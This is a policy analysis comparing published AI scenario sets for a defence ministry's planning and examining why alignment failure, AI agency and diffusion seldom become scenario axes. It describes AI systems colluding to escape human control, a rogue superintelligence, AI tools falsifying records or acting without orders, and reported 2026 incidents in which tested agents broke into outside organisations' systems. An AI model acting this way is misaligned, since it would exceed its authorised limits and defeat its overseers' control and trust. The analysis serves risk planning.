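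The other axis has four outcomes, so the set has eight scenarios:

| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: Washington takes direct control of AI development, and others fall more than a year behind |
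| US adversaries gain power | *Cold War 2*: China draws level, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China spreads its influence by exporting surveillance technology |
| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and many state and non-state actors deploy it | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems work together and escape human control |
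| AGI development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which the United States and China both evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent decline and considers military action |

Pavel and colleagues used a result of AGI development as their outcome axis and worked out what could lead to it. The ministry used causes for both of its axes: its planners assumed a pace of AI progress and a leading country, then worked out what would happen to their forces.

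Each column of the table contains all four endings, so centralisation alone can't explain which one happens. The ending also depends on other assumptions, which Pavel and colleagues list after each scenario. In *Cold War 2*, AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can develop it, while in *The Wild Frontier* it is cheap and easy to develop. Both scenarios count as decentralised, yet the cost of AGI has a large effect on who holds power at the end. Cost could have been an axis, but readers have to compare the lists of assumptions to find it.

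The balance between offence and defence is another hidden uncertainty. In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at fixing them, so the US government decides against spreading it widely. In the coalition scenario, defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, and wide deployment helps society protect itself. Planners who want to know which of these futures is coming should probably watch this balance at least as closely as the number of developers.

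Some stories also sit uneasily in their boxes:

- *The AGI Coup* is in the column where one actor leads, but the AGI in it comes from a few rich companies racing one another.
- *Cold War 2* counts as a gain for US adversaries even though the two countries end up roughly equal. Pavel and colleagues considered adding a fifth outcome, in which both sides gain in proportion, but decided that such gains usually favour one side and covered them under the first two outcomes.
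- They define the halt outcome as one in which AGI "has no impact on geopolitics". *Mushroom Cloud Computing* is about a possible war over AGI, which would be a very large impact.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are not fully independent. Centralisation affects who gains power, and government decisions affect centralisation, so they discuss the connection separately in each scenario. This is reasonable for a set meant to broaden policymakers' thinking. Starting from an ending also makes writers explain outcomes they might otherwise never reach, as backwards logic does in a workshop, but it is less helpful for choosing signposts. By the time the ministry's analysts could confirm that US adversaries had gained power, its supplier contract would probably have run for years. They would need to monitor the assumptions instead, such as the cost of training a leading model.

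### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident policy argument about AI depends on hidden assumptions. People who want to put most resources into frontier research usually assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman's three questions are meant to expose these assumptions.

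The first question is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can keep improving itself. The alternative is what Sullivan and Feldman call "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It is bounded because progress reaches limits, at least for a while, and jagged because a system may be brilliant at mathematics but struggle with judgement.

The second axis is whether rivals can catch up easily. They might steal a model's trained parameters, find ways to train good models on older hardware, or train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one (distillation). Catching up is hard if leading AI depends on things that are difficult to copy, such as specialised hardware, unusual data and experienced staff.

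The third axis is whether China is racing to the frontier. If it isn't, Beijing concentrates on putting existing AI to use and waits to copy American breakthroughs. It may still occasionally release a large model to encourage the United States to stay focused on the frontier.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Washington's main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
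| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Manage a large lead and earn other countries' trust |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Prepare for threats that it can't contain |
| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Decide what to do with a brief lead |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Keep investing in research and get American systems into wide use early |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Strengthen a comfortable lead and concentrate on safety |
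| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

The case for export controls on chips depends on which world one assumes. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as the government could enforce them. In World Five, they would keep them to slow China down, while trying not to hinder American sales abroad. In World Three, the value of the controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China can make its own advanced chips, the controls are nearly useless. If it catches up by theft or distillation, they can still delay it somewhat. In World Seven, the controls bring less benefit and, in extreme cases, might harm the United States.

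Sullivan and Feldman want the government to choose the world it thinks most likely as a base case and test each proposal against it. They also want it to look for policies that would work in the most dangerous worlds too, and for policies it could reverse if its choice proved wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along the three axes and update the odds. Assigning odds clearly departs from intuitive logics. It has practical value for a government that can't prepare equally for eight futures, but the quality of the plan depends on how accurate the odds are.

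The axes affect one another here too, as Sullivan and Feldman recognise. Whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States achieves superintelligence. Worlds Two and Four would then last only until Beijing noticed, and would become Worlds One and Three. Worlds Two and Four may therefore be better understood as early stages of the other two than as separate outcomes.

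Sullivan and Feldman also use "diffusion" in a different sense from the usual one in this subject, which is the spread of dangerous capability to rogue states and non-state actors. They tend to call that "proliferation". By "diffusion" they mostly mean the spread and adoption of AI systems abroad, which Washington should promote when the systems are American. Without this distinction, a reader could take diffusion as a "core pillar" of US policy in World Seven to mean that the US should spread dangerous capability.

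They don't regard the three axes as permanent. If superintelligence were clearly within reach, the plateau pole would become irrelevant, and they suggest a new axis could separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Adding that axis to the existing three would give sixteen worlds, but the distinction would mean nothing in the eight without superintelligence. Using it to replace the axis with the plateau pole would keep the number at eight.

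### CFR's four quadrants

CFR's matrix is the closest of the three to the ministry's in form. Its first axis is the number of actors that will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the survey form, defines the poles as two to three actors and dozens. The second axis is international governance, which ranges from coherent, where all major countries follow common, enforceable rules, to fragmented, where each has its own competing framework.

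| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Two to three actors** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| **Dozens of actors** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

A world with eight capable developers would fall somewhere between the poles, and the matrix has no box for it. A later question on the survey form does cover this case, with five or more actors at or near the frontier as one possible answer.

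Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses, some partial, between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed the world on each axis with a slider from 0 to 100. Brandt and Segal therefore used the matrix as a grid rather than a set of frames.

Respondents were divided about whether AI capability would stay concentrated (46 per cent) or spread (54 per cent), and only 10 per cent gave a score between 40 and 60. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two groups hold incompatible views of how AI will develop. One group expects that larger models, more data and more computing power will keep producing better AI, so the frontier will remain expensive. The other expects breakthroughs that make leading models smaller and cheaper. The survey didn't test this explanation directly, and Brandt and Segal note that respondents may have interpreted "diffusion"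 differently.

The respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80 per cent put its coherence in 2035 below 50 on the scale, and the median was 29. Planners in the ministry's workshop would want to ask whether governance is still uncertain enough to be an axis, or whether they should treat fragmented governance as a predetermined element. They could justify keeping the axis because the respondents were not very confident in their estimates, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident, which could overturn the expected outcome, would push countries towards more coherent governance.

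Capability passes the uncertainty test more easily, although the even split partly reflects who answered. Among respondents aged 65 or over, who made up 41 per cent of those who gave their age, 32 per cent expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. A younger group might well have produced a majority for concentration. The respondents were also overwhelmingly based in North America and came from CFR's members and a network of foreign policy institutes, so they don't represent experts in general.

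### What "progress" and "leads" mean

The ministry's first axis is the pace of AI progress. Only Sullivan and Feldman use a similar axis, but it is mainly about where progress ends up. If AI improved very quickly until 2032 and then reached a limit well short of superintelligence, the ministry would put that future in its "accelerates" row, while Sullivan and Feldman would probably call it bounded. The ministry's axis might suit its purposes better, because a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to make a six-year procurement plan obsolete.

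The other two sets mostly leave out the pace of AI progress. Pavel and colleagues take the arrival of AGI as given, except in the scenarios where it halts. CFR defines the frontier as whatever is technically possible at the time, so a respondent who expects superintelligence by 2035 and one who expects slightly better versions of today's tools can give the same score for concentration. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also examines US–China competition without judging whether or when AGI will emerge. Leaving out pace makes it easier to ask about power without first settling how the technology will develop, but for a ministry buying equipment, that question is a large part of the problem.

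The treatment of leadership varies just as much. Pavel and colleagues ask who has gained power by the end, which depends on how countries use AI as well as on who has the best models. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, China benefits from commercial use, industrial robots and social control, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Sullivan and Feldman generally start from an American lead and ask whether China is trying to overtake it. They have no axis for which country leads, and a Chinese victory appears as a danger within World One. CFR's axis is the number of leading actors, and whether the United States or China will dominate is a separate question on the survey form.

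The worst scenario for the ministry's single-supplier contract was *Other Platform*, in which AI progress accelerates and China leads. In Sullivan and Feldman's set, the nearest equivalent is a possible turn of events in one of eight worlds. They are advising Washington, which wants to prevent the United States from falling behind. An ally has less influence over who leads and may have to live with the result. It also has to consider whether Washington will keep selling it the best systems, but none of the three sets has an axis for the reliability of American alliances. The ministry can use the questions in these sets, but it should be careful about adopting a whole matrix.

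### What security leaders are unsure about

The choice of axes also depends on whose uncertainty the planners start with. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, drew on interviews with senior national-security figures and some experts on the economics of AI. All four authors work for OpenAI. They thank eighteen people for speaking with them, among them former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. (One of the eighteen is OpenAI's chief economist.)

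None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The interviewees worried about shorter decision times, cyberattacks, biological threats, and authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance.

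They often named adoption as the decisive factor, meaning whether armed forces and other institutions can make AI part of how they work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". None of the three scenario sets has an axis for this. Sullivan and Feldman discuss military adoption in their stories, and the RAND coalition scenario assumes that American organisations adopt AGI quickly, but neither set covers a case in which a country leads in AI and its armed forces can't use it.

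This may be partly because the basic method leaves out the planners' own organisation, including its ability to absorb new technology. But adoption by other countries is an outside force. The ministry could ask whether Chinese forces will absorb AI faster than American ones, and the answer might matter more in 2032 than which country has the better model.

Pruet and colleagues also drew up their own list of twelve technical uncertainties. It is not a tally of the interviewees' answers. They chose uncertainties that AI developers could help to reduce, which may be why adoption is missing. The twelve fall under three headings:

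- **Force and deterrence.** When and how will AI speed up militarily important science? How far will it reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks? What would let it outdo people at strategy and negotiation?
- **National resources.** Will computing power become a decisive resource? How far will the computing available for running AI affect a country's growth and military advantage? How much computing and research will it take to reach important levels of capability, and how will the costs change?
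- **Knowledge of rivals.** Will AI work out secrets from information that isn't secret? How good will it be at turning incomplete or deceptive data into useful options? How much will it shorten decisions, how well will it predict and influence behaviour, and could it make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can't observe?

The question about resources for attacks is directly about diffusion, because attacks that needed fewer resources would put serious harm within reach of smaller groups. Alignment failure is not among the twelve. Pruet and colleagues treat it as a subject that already gets attention inside the large AI companies, and they concentrate on relations between nations. That focus makes sense for a short paper, but a defence planner who relied on the list to find axes would leave out alignment failure without having considered whether to include it.

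Several of the twelve, such as the speed of military science, would make better axes than "plateaus or accelerates" for particular decisions. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines progress ten times as fast. Ten years later, the field would have made what used to be a century of progress. The last of the twelve planned American *Columbia*-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but detection technology would already be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers might have expected at the end of its service life. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but a navy choosing what to build could use an axis based on it.

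Pruet and colleagues also distinguish two limiting cases of progress, one in which AI capabilities improve gently as developers add resources, and one in which they jump abruptly and a small lead can bring a decisive advantage. Suppose one country leads in AI and a rival that is permanently behind can either wait or attack the leader's AI programme. If capabilities improve gently, attacking would be worse for the rival than waiting, but if they jump, waiting might leave it at the leader's mercy, so it has a stronger reason to attack early. Both cases could involve very fast progress, so the ministry's matrix would put them in the same row, although the risk of war is quite different.

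Pruet and colleagues question whether it makes a big difference when much more capable AI arrives. They argue that the dispute is now largely between two years and ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. This is a good reason to start reforms now, but it doesn't help the ministry decide on a contract that ends in 2032, because two years from now is near the start of the contract and ten years from now is after it ends.

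## Why alignment failure and AI agency rarely become axes

Pavel and colleagues, CFR, and Sullivan and Feldman do not use alignment failure or AI agency as an axis, though both come up in their stories or survey questions. Planners seldom publish the axes they rejected, so the best evidence of their reasons is what they assumed, which combinations they discarded and whom they consulted. This evidence supports some explanations well, while others remain inferences.

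### Assuming that alignment works

The simplest way to keep an uncertainty off the axes is to assume how it turns out. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, Pavel and colleagues openly assume that policymakers and developers can make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. They call this a significant assumption and acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether and how anyone could achieve it. *The New '90s*, in which the United States takes a commanding lead, also relies on alignment succeeding.

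*The AGI Coup* reverses the assumption. In its scenario, a few rich companies race to build AGI, then use it to speed up their own research and for tasks such as chip design. Armed forces come to depend on it too. In their hurry, the companies use inadequate training methods and controls, and the systems have the inclination and the opportunity to seek power, coordinating with one another. By the time people notice the misbehaviour, society depends on the systems too heavily for anyone to turn them off.

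The story needs four things to be true, and the evidence gets thinner as the list goes on:

- AI systems can come to pursue goals that harm people. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which systems learned unintended goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.
- Human oversight fails. People tend to defer to automated judgements, especially when they are rushed or can't easily check the answer. Some developers also plan to use AI to oversee more advanced AI, which could compound errors.
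- The systems collude effectively, on a larger scale than any research has shown.
- Together they can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues find this difficult to assess and don't try to explain how it would happen.

They also say that the assumption about alignment is independent of their assumptions about geopolitics and markets. For anyone building a matrix, this is a reason to make alignment an axis, particularly since the two axes they did choose affect each other. (*The AGI Coup* casts some doubt on the claim of independence, since it blames the failure on companies racing for a market.)

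When alignment is left among the assumptions, it is hard to see how much it matters. The coalition story has many developers, allied export controls and a balance between attack and defence. *The AGI Coup* has a handful of companies and very fast automated research, so the two differ in much more than alignment. A cleaner test would change only the reliability of AGI in the coalition story. The rapid adoption that gave the democracies their advantage would then become their main weakness, because they would have spread unreliable systems through their companies, universities and defence organisations.

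Still, every scenario set has to hold something fixed. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that one of them is failing. A written, monitored assumption can largely substitute for an axis. All four of the ministry's stories assume that military AI does what its users intend, but the ministry neither wrote this assumption down nor set a signpost that would show it failing.

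Events in 2026 make this assumption harder to defend. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. These incidents don't amount to loss of control as defined earlier, because they happened during testing and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them. But they show that leading developers can't always keep their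 systems within the limits they set, and a ministry that buys those systems shouldn't assume it will do better.

### Relevant only when AI advances far enough

Planners may also decide that alignment matters only at one end of another axis, and CFG documents this reasoning. It built its scenarios from nine core yes-or-no parameters. One, "scalable alignment", is whether someone knows a robust method for making AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to give them accurate feedback. Another is whether AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast.

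When CFG narrowed its combinations, it reasoned that AI systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic if they can't automate AI research. It therefore considered alignment "less critical" in those futures. This reasoning concerned the quarter of all possible combinations that have neither scalable alignment nor automated research.

The same reasoning would discourage a group from using alignment as an axis. Suppose the ministry crossed alignment with AI progress. If alignment hardly matters when progress plateaus, the two plateau boxes contain almost the same story, and the workshop has effectively produced three scenarios. A facilitator who wants four would look for a different axis. This is an inference, but Sullivan and Feldman come close to it when they suggest separating beneficial from dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence is clearly within reach.

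CFG's rule is reasonable for the problem of aligning systems that people can no longer evaluate, but it doesn't cover ordinary alignment failures. CFG has a separate parameter for economically useful agents, which can plan and reliably complete common office tasks of more than five steps. Its scheme therefore allows a future with many useful agents and no automated AI research.

*Branch Line*, the ministry's quietest scenario, could easily be that future, even without superintelligence. If some of its cheap maintenance tools learned to falsify their repair records, several armies would find out in the same week of a crisis that their vehicles wouldn't start.

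The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) supports this objection. One of its key findings is that AI systems operating outside human control could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. Two of its five scenarios involve slower progress. Security measures contain most harms in *Slow Burn* but are less effective in *Open Frontier*. The two scenarios don't differ only in alignment, because people also use AI much more in *Open Frontier* and the Government Office for Science counts criminal misuse as part of security. But they show that planners can write two quite different scenarios in which progress slows.

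### A quadrant with nothing to plan for

A scenario in which nobody can control AI may seem useless to an organisation that has to decide what to buy. If a ministry is comparing two budgets, and its forces, government and country all lose control of events in one quadrant of the matrix, both budgets do equally badly there, so the quadrant doesn't help the ministry choose between them.

There is written evidence that planners feel this way about such scenarios. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About thirty people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI wrote the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

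One of its scenarios is *Rogue ASI*, in which people build a superintelligence and can't control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that once such a system can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. Many participants who discussed this scenario suggested that even extensive planning might fail, because people may be unable to imagine the risks. They considered destroying electronics around the world with electromagnetic pulses, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

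The workshop shows that planners can find the scenario close to hopeless. Others may have left control off their axes for the same reason, which is plausible but an inference.

But the participants also proposed networks with no internet connection, stockpiles, backup systems that don't rely on computers, and international agreements to prevent anyone from building a rogue superintelligence. One of them compared the preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams or deliveries. A country that prepares for this threat would be better able to withstand many other disasters. Similarly, if the ministry trained its units to operate for a week without AI, they would also cope better with a criminal attack or a supplier's bankruptcy.

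Cass-Beggs and da Mota put more weight on prevention than on response. A scenario can be valuable if it changes earlier decisions, even if nothing useful can be done at the end of it. Such a scenario is more helpful to a government that can negotiate over AI development than to a ministry choosing between suppliers, and a small ally would have limited influence over a treaty.

Planners also choose their own poles, which weakens the objection. Human extinction would be a poor pole for a procurement exercise. The ministry could instead use "military AI systems often pursue unintended aims, but staff can still shut them down". Planners would then still have many decisions to make, such as how many units should depend on the same model, who may switch a system off, and how often people should inspect vehicles themselves.

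### A consequence of racing

In published scenarios, such as *The AGI Coup*, AI systems tend to go wrong because their developers were racing. In *Take-Off*, the fastest of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, competing developers give safety a lower priority, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. In *Rogue ASI*, cautious companies build safe systems, but more reckless companies overtake them. CFG likewise expects an arms race to make developers more likely to cut corners, and a large lead to give the front-runner more time to work on alignment.

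If racing determines whether alignment succeeds, planners with an axis for racing don't need another for alignment. CFG applied similar reasoning when it removed job loss from its core parameters, because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become, but it kept scalable alignment. The link between racing and alignment is well documented, but the claim that planners have left alignment off their axes because of it is only an inference.

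One way to test the idea is to cross the two uncertainties and see whether the mixed boxes are believable:

| | Developers keep control | Developers lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers race** | *Hypercompetition*, in the Canadian report | *The AGI Coup*; *Rogue ASI* |
| **Developers take their time** | *The New '90s* comes closest | No scenario in the RAND or Canadian sets |

In *Hypercompetition*, two or more rivals race to superintelligence, and each keeps control of its own system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this unlikely but describe how it could happen, with trustworthy AI systems overseeing more capable ones.

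The empty box would hold a story about a careful developer that faces little competition, spends years on safety and fails anyway. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite experts who argue that a lesser intelligence may never be able to keep lasting control of a vastly superior one, in which case extra time wouldn't be enough. A minister who had read only the stories about racing might conclude that a treaty to slow the race would solve the problem.

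Alignment also affects racing. In *The Corked Bottle*, an AI malfunction prompts the treaty. The Canadian report assumes that people will adopt AI more widely if it is easier to control, so successful alignment could encourage developers to compete even harder. Since alignment can start or stop a race, there is some case for treating it as a cause.

### Who is in the room

The ministry's two AI specialists rated the impact of alignment failure higher than their colleagues did, but alignment failure still lost the vote. This does not by itself show that security planners overlook alignment, or that including more technical experts would correct this.

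RAND's experience suggests that technical expertise is not enough to make alignment an axis. Some of the AI experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed worried about losing control of AGI, but the interviews produced an axis for centralisation and none for alignment.

The people who draw up the first list may matter more than those who comment on it. CFG's own team identified the parameters, including scalable alignment, before twenty outside experts commented on draft scenarios. The experts included AI forecasters and specialists in Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations from the consultation. Before the Ottawa workshop, participants received a background paper that set out the uncertainties and the scenarios. The people who wrote it work, or worked, for a CIGI programme on global risks from AI, so it is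 unsurprising that they included control.

The scenario sets by CFG and by Cass-Beggs and da Mota are the clearest examples of treating alignment as a separate uncertainty, but they are not entirely independent, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among the experts CFG consulted.

Professional background may also influence how people react to a scenario. One participant in Ottawa said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that the two groups would choose different axes.

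It is only an inference that planners leave out alignment because it belongs to another department. A defence ministry can't retrain a supplier's model, and its staff may reasonably think that a science ministry or a safety institute should deal with the problem. The choice of parameters could also depend on the decisions being made. CFG, for example, looked for parameters that could change major decisions, such as how to direct billions in AI investment or which safety research to prioritise. Applying the same test to a defence procurement contract would produce a different list of parameters.

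The British set fits this explanation, because the Government Office for Science wrote it for every department and included control in one of its uncertainties. The original 2023 set already had an uncertainty called "Safety", so control can't have been included because of the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that helped produce the 2026 edition.

### Which country leads, and whether it controls what it built

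AI agency is also hard to use as an axis because many security planners begin by asking which country will lead in AI, and so assume that the leader controls its systems. The ministry measures leadership by whose systems win military trials, but winning them makes a country more powerful only if those systems will do what its government wants.

Pavel and colleagues define their outcomes by which states gain or lose power, so they have to classify a world run by AGI systems as "both lose power". Human control of AGI matters just as much in some of their other scenarios. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, AGI helps China partly because subordinates tend to tell autocrats what they want to hear, whereas an AGI adviser would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". If the adviser were neither, a leader who trusted it would be worse informed than before, and China's supposed advantage could become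 a liability.

The Ottawa workshop shows how strongly the assumption of human control can affect a discussion. One group considered a future in which only China had a superintelligence. Some participants called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits. Participants were less worried about an American superintelligence because they regarded the United States as an ally with similar values. Both scenarios stipulated that people could control the system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did not write separate American and Chinese versions of *Rogue ASI*, in which, in their words, "the AI is the enemy". They also treated one rogue system and several as the same scenario, since the consequences for humanity would be similar.

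The ministry could remove the assumption by changing its poles from "the United States leads" and "China leads" to "the most capable AI systems are built and run in the United States" and "the most capable AI systems are built and run in China". The new poles say where the systems are and leave open who directs them. Each then covers two different situations:

| | The government and developers control the systems | The systems often act without orders |
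|---|---|---|
| **Built and run in the United States** | Washington decides which allies get the best systems, and the ministry can bargain with it | Washington wants to help, but American suppliers can't promise how their systems will behave inside allied networks |
| **Built and run in China** | Beijing can use its systems against the ministry's forces, and can also call them off | Chinese systems enter allied networks on their own initiative, and Beijing may not know about it or be able to stop them |

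Suppose that in 2030, in *Other Platform*, a Chinese cyber system breaks into the ministry's logistics network. In the original version, China ordered the break-in, and the ministry would threaten retaliation to deter another. In the revised version, Beijing did not order it. A threat would do little good, because deterrence works only on a government that can prevent further attacks, and retaliation might start a war over something neither side intended. The ministry would do better to have agreed with Beijing in advance on a way to exchange technical information.

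In *Express*, the American supplier's planning system might begin moving fuel between allied bases without approval. Washington would still be friendly, but if American forces used the same system, they would have the same problem and could spare little help. The ministry's original matrix has no place for a future in which the alliance holds and the United States leads, but American AI puts the ministry's forces at risk.

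It would still matter which country the systems were in. The emergency measures in the Canadian report include isolating or destroying the data centre where a rogue system is running, which a government could do far more easily on its own territory. A planner therefore needs to ask about control as well as who leads.

Agency deserves attention even if alignment succeeds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe "gradual disempowerment", in which competition pushes organisations to automate one decision after another until people have little economic or political influence. An axis for alignment failure would miss this, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its user asked. For example, an officer might have only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation because the other side's machine responds in eleven. The officer is still formally in charge but has little time to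 judge the recommendation.

### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2025) made agency the main difference between two economic scenarios. In Tool World, AI consists of specialised tools that make people more productive. In Agent World, AI agents perform tasks on their own at least as well as people do and can copy themselves. Sytsma presents the scenarios as boundary cases that show a range of possible outcomes, not as predictions.

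He compared them using an endogenous growth model, in which the economy's own research and investment drive its growth, and ran simulations from 2025 to 2045 with varying inputs. The economy grew faster in Agent World than in Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

A steady gap of 3.8 points for twenty years would make one economy only about 2.1 times as large as the other (1.038²⁰ ≈ 2.1), so the higher figure probably reflects simulations with explosive growth, some of which made Agent World several orders of magnitude larger. The median gap of 2.6 points would give a ratio of about 1.7, probably a better guide to a typical run.

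Most of the benefit comes only when agents make up nearly all of the research workforce. At a share of 90 per cent or more, Agent World's growth advantage reached at least 25 percentage points by 2045, while partial use of agents brought much smaller gains. Under the model, governments and companies therefore have a strong incentive to remove people from research almost completely. A matrix with an axis for the pace of AI progress would show the faster growth but might not show what people had given up to get it.

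Sytsma assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment in Agent World. He calculates that benefits outside the model, such as greater safety or stability, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify forgoing agents until 2045. How hard that threshold is to meet depends on the assumption. If an alignment failure in Agent World would do damage worth twenty times annual GDP, then in a simple expected-loss calculation, a 6 per cent chance of failure would be enough to reach the lower figure, and a 14 per cent chance would reach the higher one.

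The comparison also mixes agency with general capability. Agent World represents the possible arrival of AGI, while the systems in Tool World remain narrow. The ministry's planners similarly combined the two when they merged agency into AI progress. A modeller could separate agency from capability by adding a third scenario with highly capable general systems that act only when asked.

Sytsma's two worlds would in any case be of limited use to the ministry as the two ends of an axis, because they partly reflect a choice. A large country could try to restrict AI to tools. The ministry can make that choice for its own forces, but it has to treat the choices of its allies and opponents as an outside uncertainty.

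### Sets that make room for control

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenario set from five possible levels of AI capability, high or low controllability, and three options for the number of leading developers, which gives thirty combinations. They developed five scenarios, three of which involve superintelligence: *Hypercompetition*, *Hyperpower* (in which a single developer controls a superintelligence), and *Rogue ASI*.

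These three allow the comparison missing from RAND's set, in which capability stays the same and control changes. The main danger changes with control, and the report's main concern is war if there are several controlled superintelligences, tyranny if there is only one, and humanity's survival if none is under control. A government that prepares only for a rival's superintelligence therefore addresses just part of the problem.

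In their Canadian scenario set, Cass-Beggs and da Mota also depart from usual practice by treating alignment failure as the expected outcome. Pavel and colleagues, by contrast, introduce successful alignment in a hopeful scenario and examine failure later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, particularly if it arrives soon, and say they included the possibility of control because it is a "fundamental premise" of current efforts to build one. Because they state this assumption openly, readers who find them too pessimistic can dispute it directly.

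Fifteen of the thirty combinations have low controllability, but only the three with superintelligence contributed to a scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose high controllability for less capable AI, partly because such systems seem easier to control. They also expected reliable AI to spread further and so create more opportunities for misuse. *Precarious Precipice*, their scenario just short of AGI, does include accidents caused by unreliable agents in defence and finance. But no scenario is built around AI that is about as capable as today's and regularly disobeys. That future matters a good deal to a ministry whose contract runs to 2032, because it could happen with systems already on sale.

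The Government Office for Science lists six uncertainties. One of them, "Security", covers whether AI will remain controllable and act as intended, and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. Combining these questions makes it difficult for a department to forget either, and some defences help with both. For example, well-protected networks make a hospital safer from extortion gangs and from AI agents that exceed their instructions.

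But a department can't tell from the combined measure which problem it has. *Open Frontier* and *Take-Off* both do poorly on security. In *Open Frontier*, AI is widely available and many harms are hard to contain with security measures, while in *Take-Off* the systems themselves are misaligned. Stricter limits on who can obtain advanced AI might help in *Open Frontier* but would do much less in *Take-Off*, where a system could be dangerous even when its user is authorised.

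In its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science included AI's effect on jobs in the uncertainty about adoption. After reviewers commented, the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. The same argument would justify separating controllability from malicious use.

The British set puts AI agency under "Adoption", as a question of how much autonomy people will grant to AI. This avoids the ministry's mistake of treating agency as a by-product of technical progress. AI reaches the same broad level of capability in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, but people remain involved in most tasks only in the first.

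The word "grant", however, covers only the autonomy that people knowingly hand over. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 went further than their developers had authorised. The ministry could cover both kinds with an axis running from "AI waits for approval" to "AI acts first", provided the planners measured what the systems did and not just what the rules allowed.

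## Why diffusion to non-state actors rarely becomes an axis

Unlike alignment failure and AI agency, the spread of AI capability gets an axis in published scenario sets. But planners usually use that axis to ask how many actors can build the best systems, or whether a rival state can catch up. A criminal gang doesn't need to do either, because it can download an open-weight model or steal a closed one. Its capability depends on how good those models are and how soon it gets them.

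### Counting developers

One of the three variables in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian workshop report, is the number of actors at the frontier: ten or more companies, one project each in the United States and China, or a single leader. Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that this covers only actors able to develop or use the most advanced systems. They expect the number to rise if, for example, developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) or fail to protect them from thieves, and either would also help gangs. But a gang using last year's model would not be counted, so the variable could stay at "single leader" while thousands of criminals acquired very capable tools.

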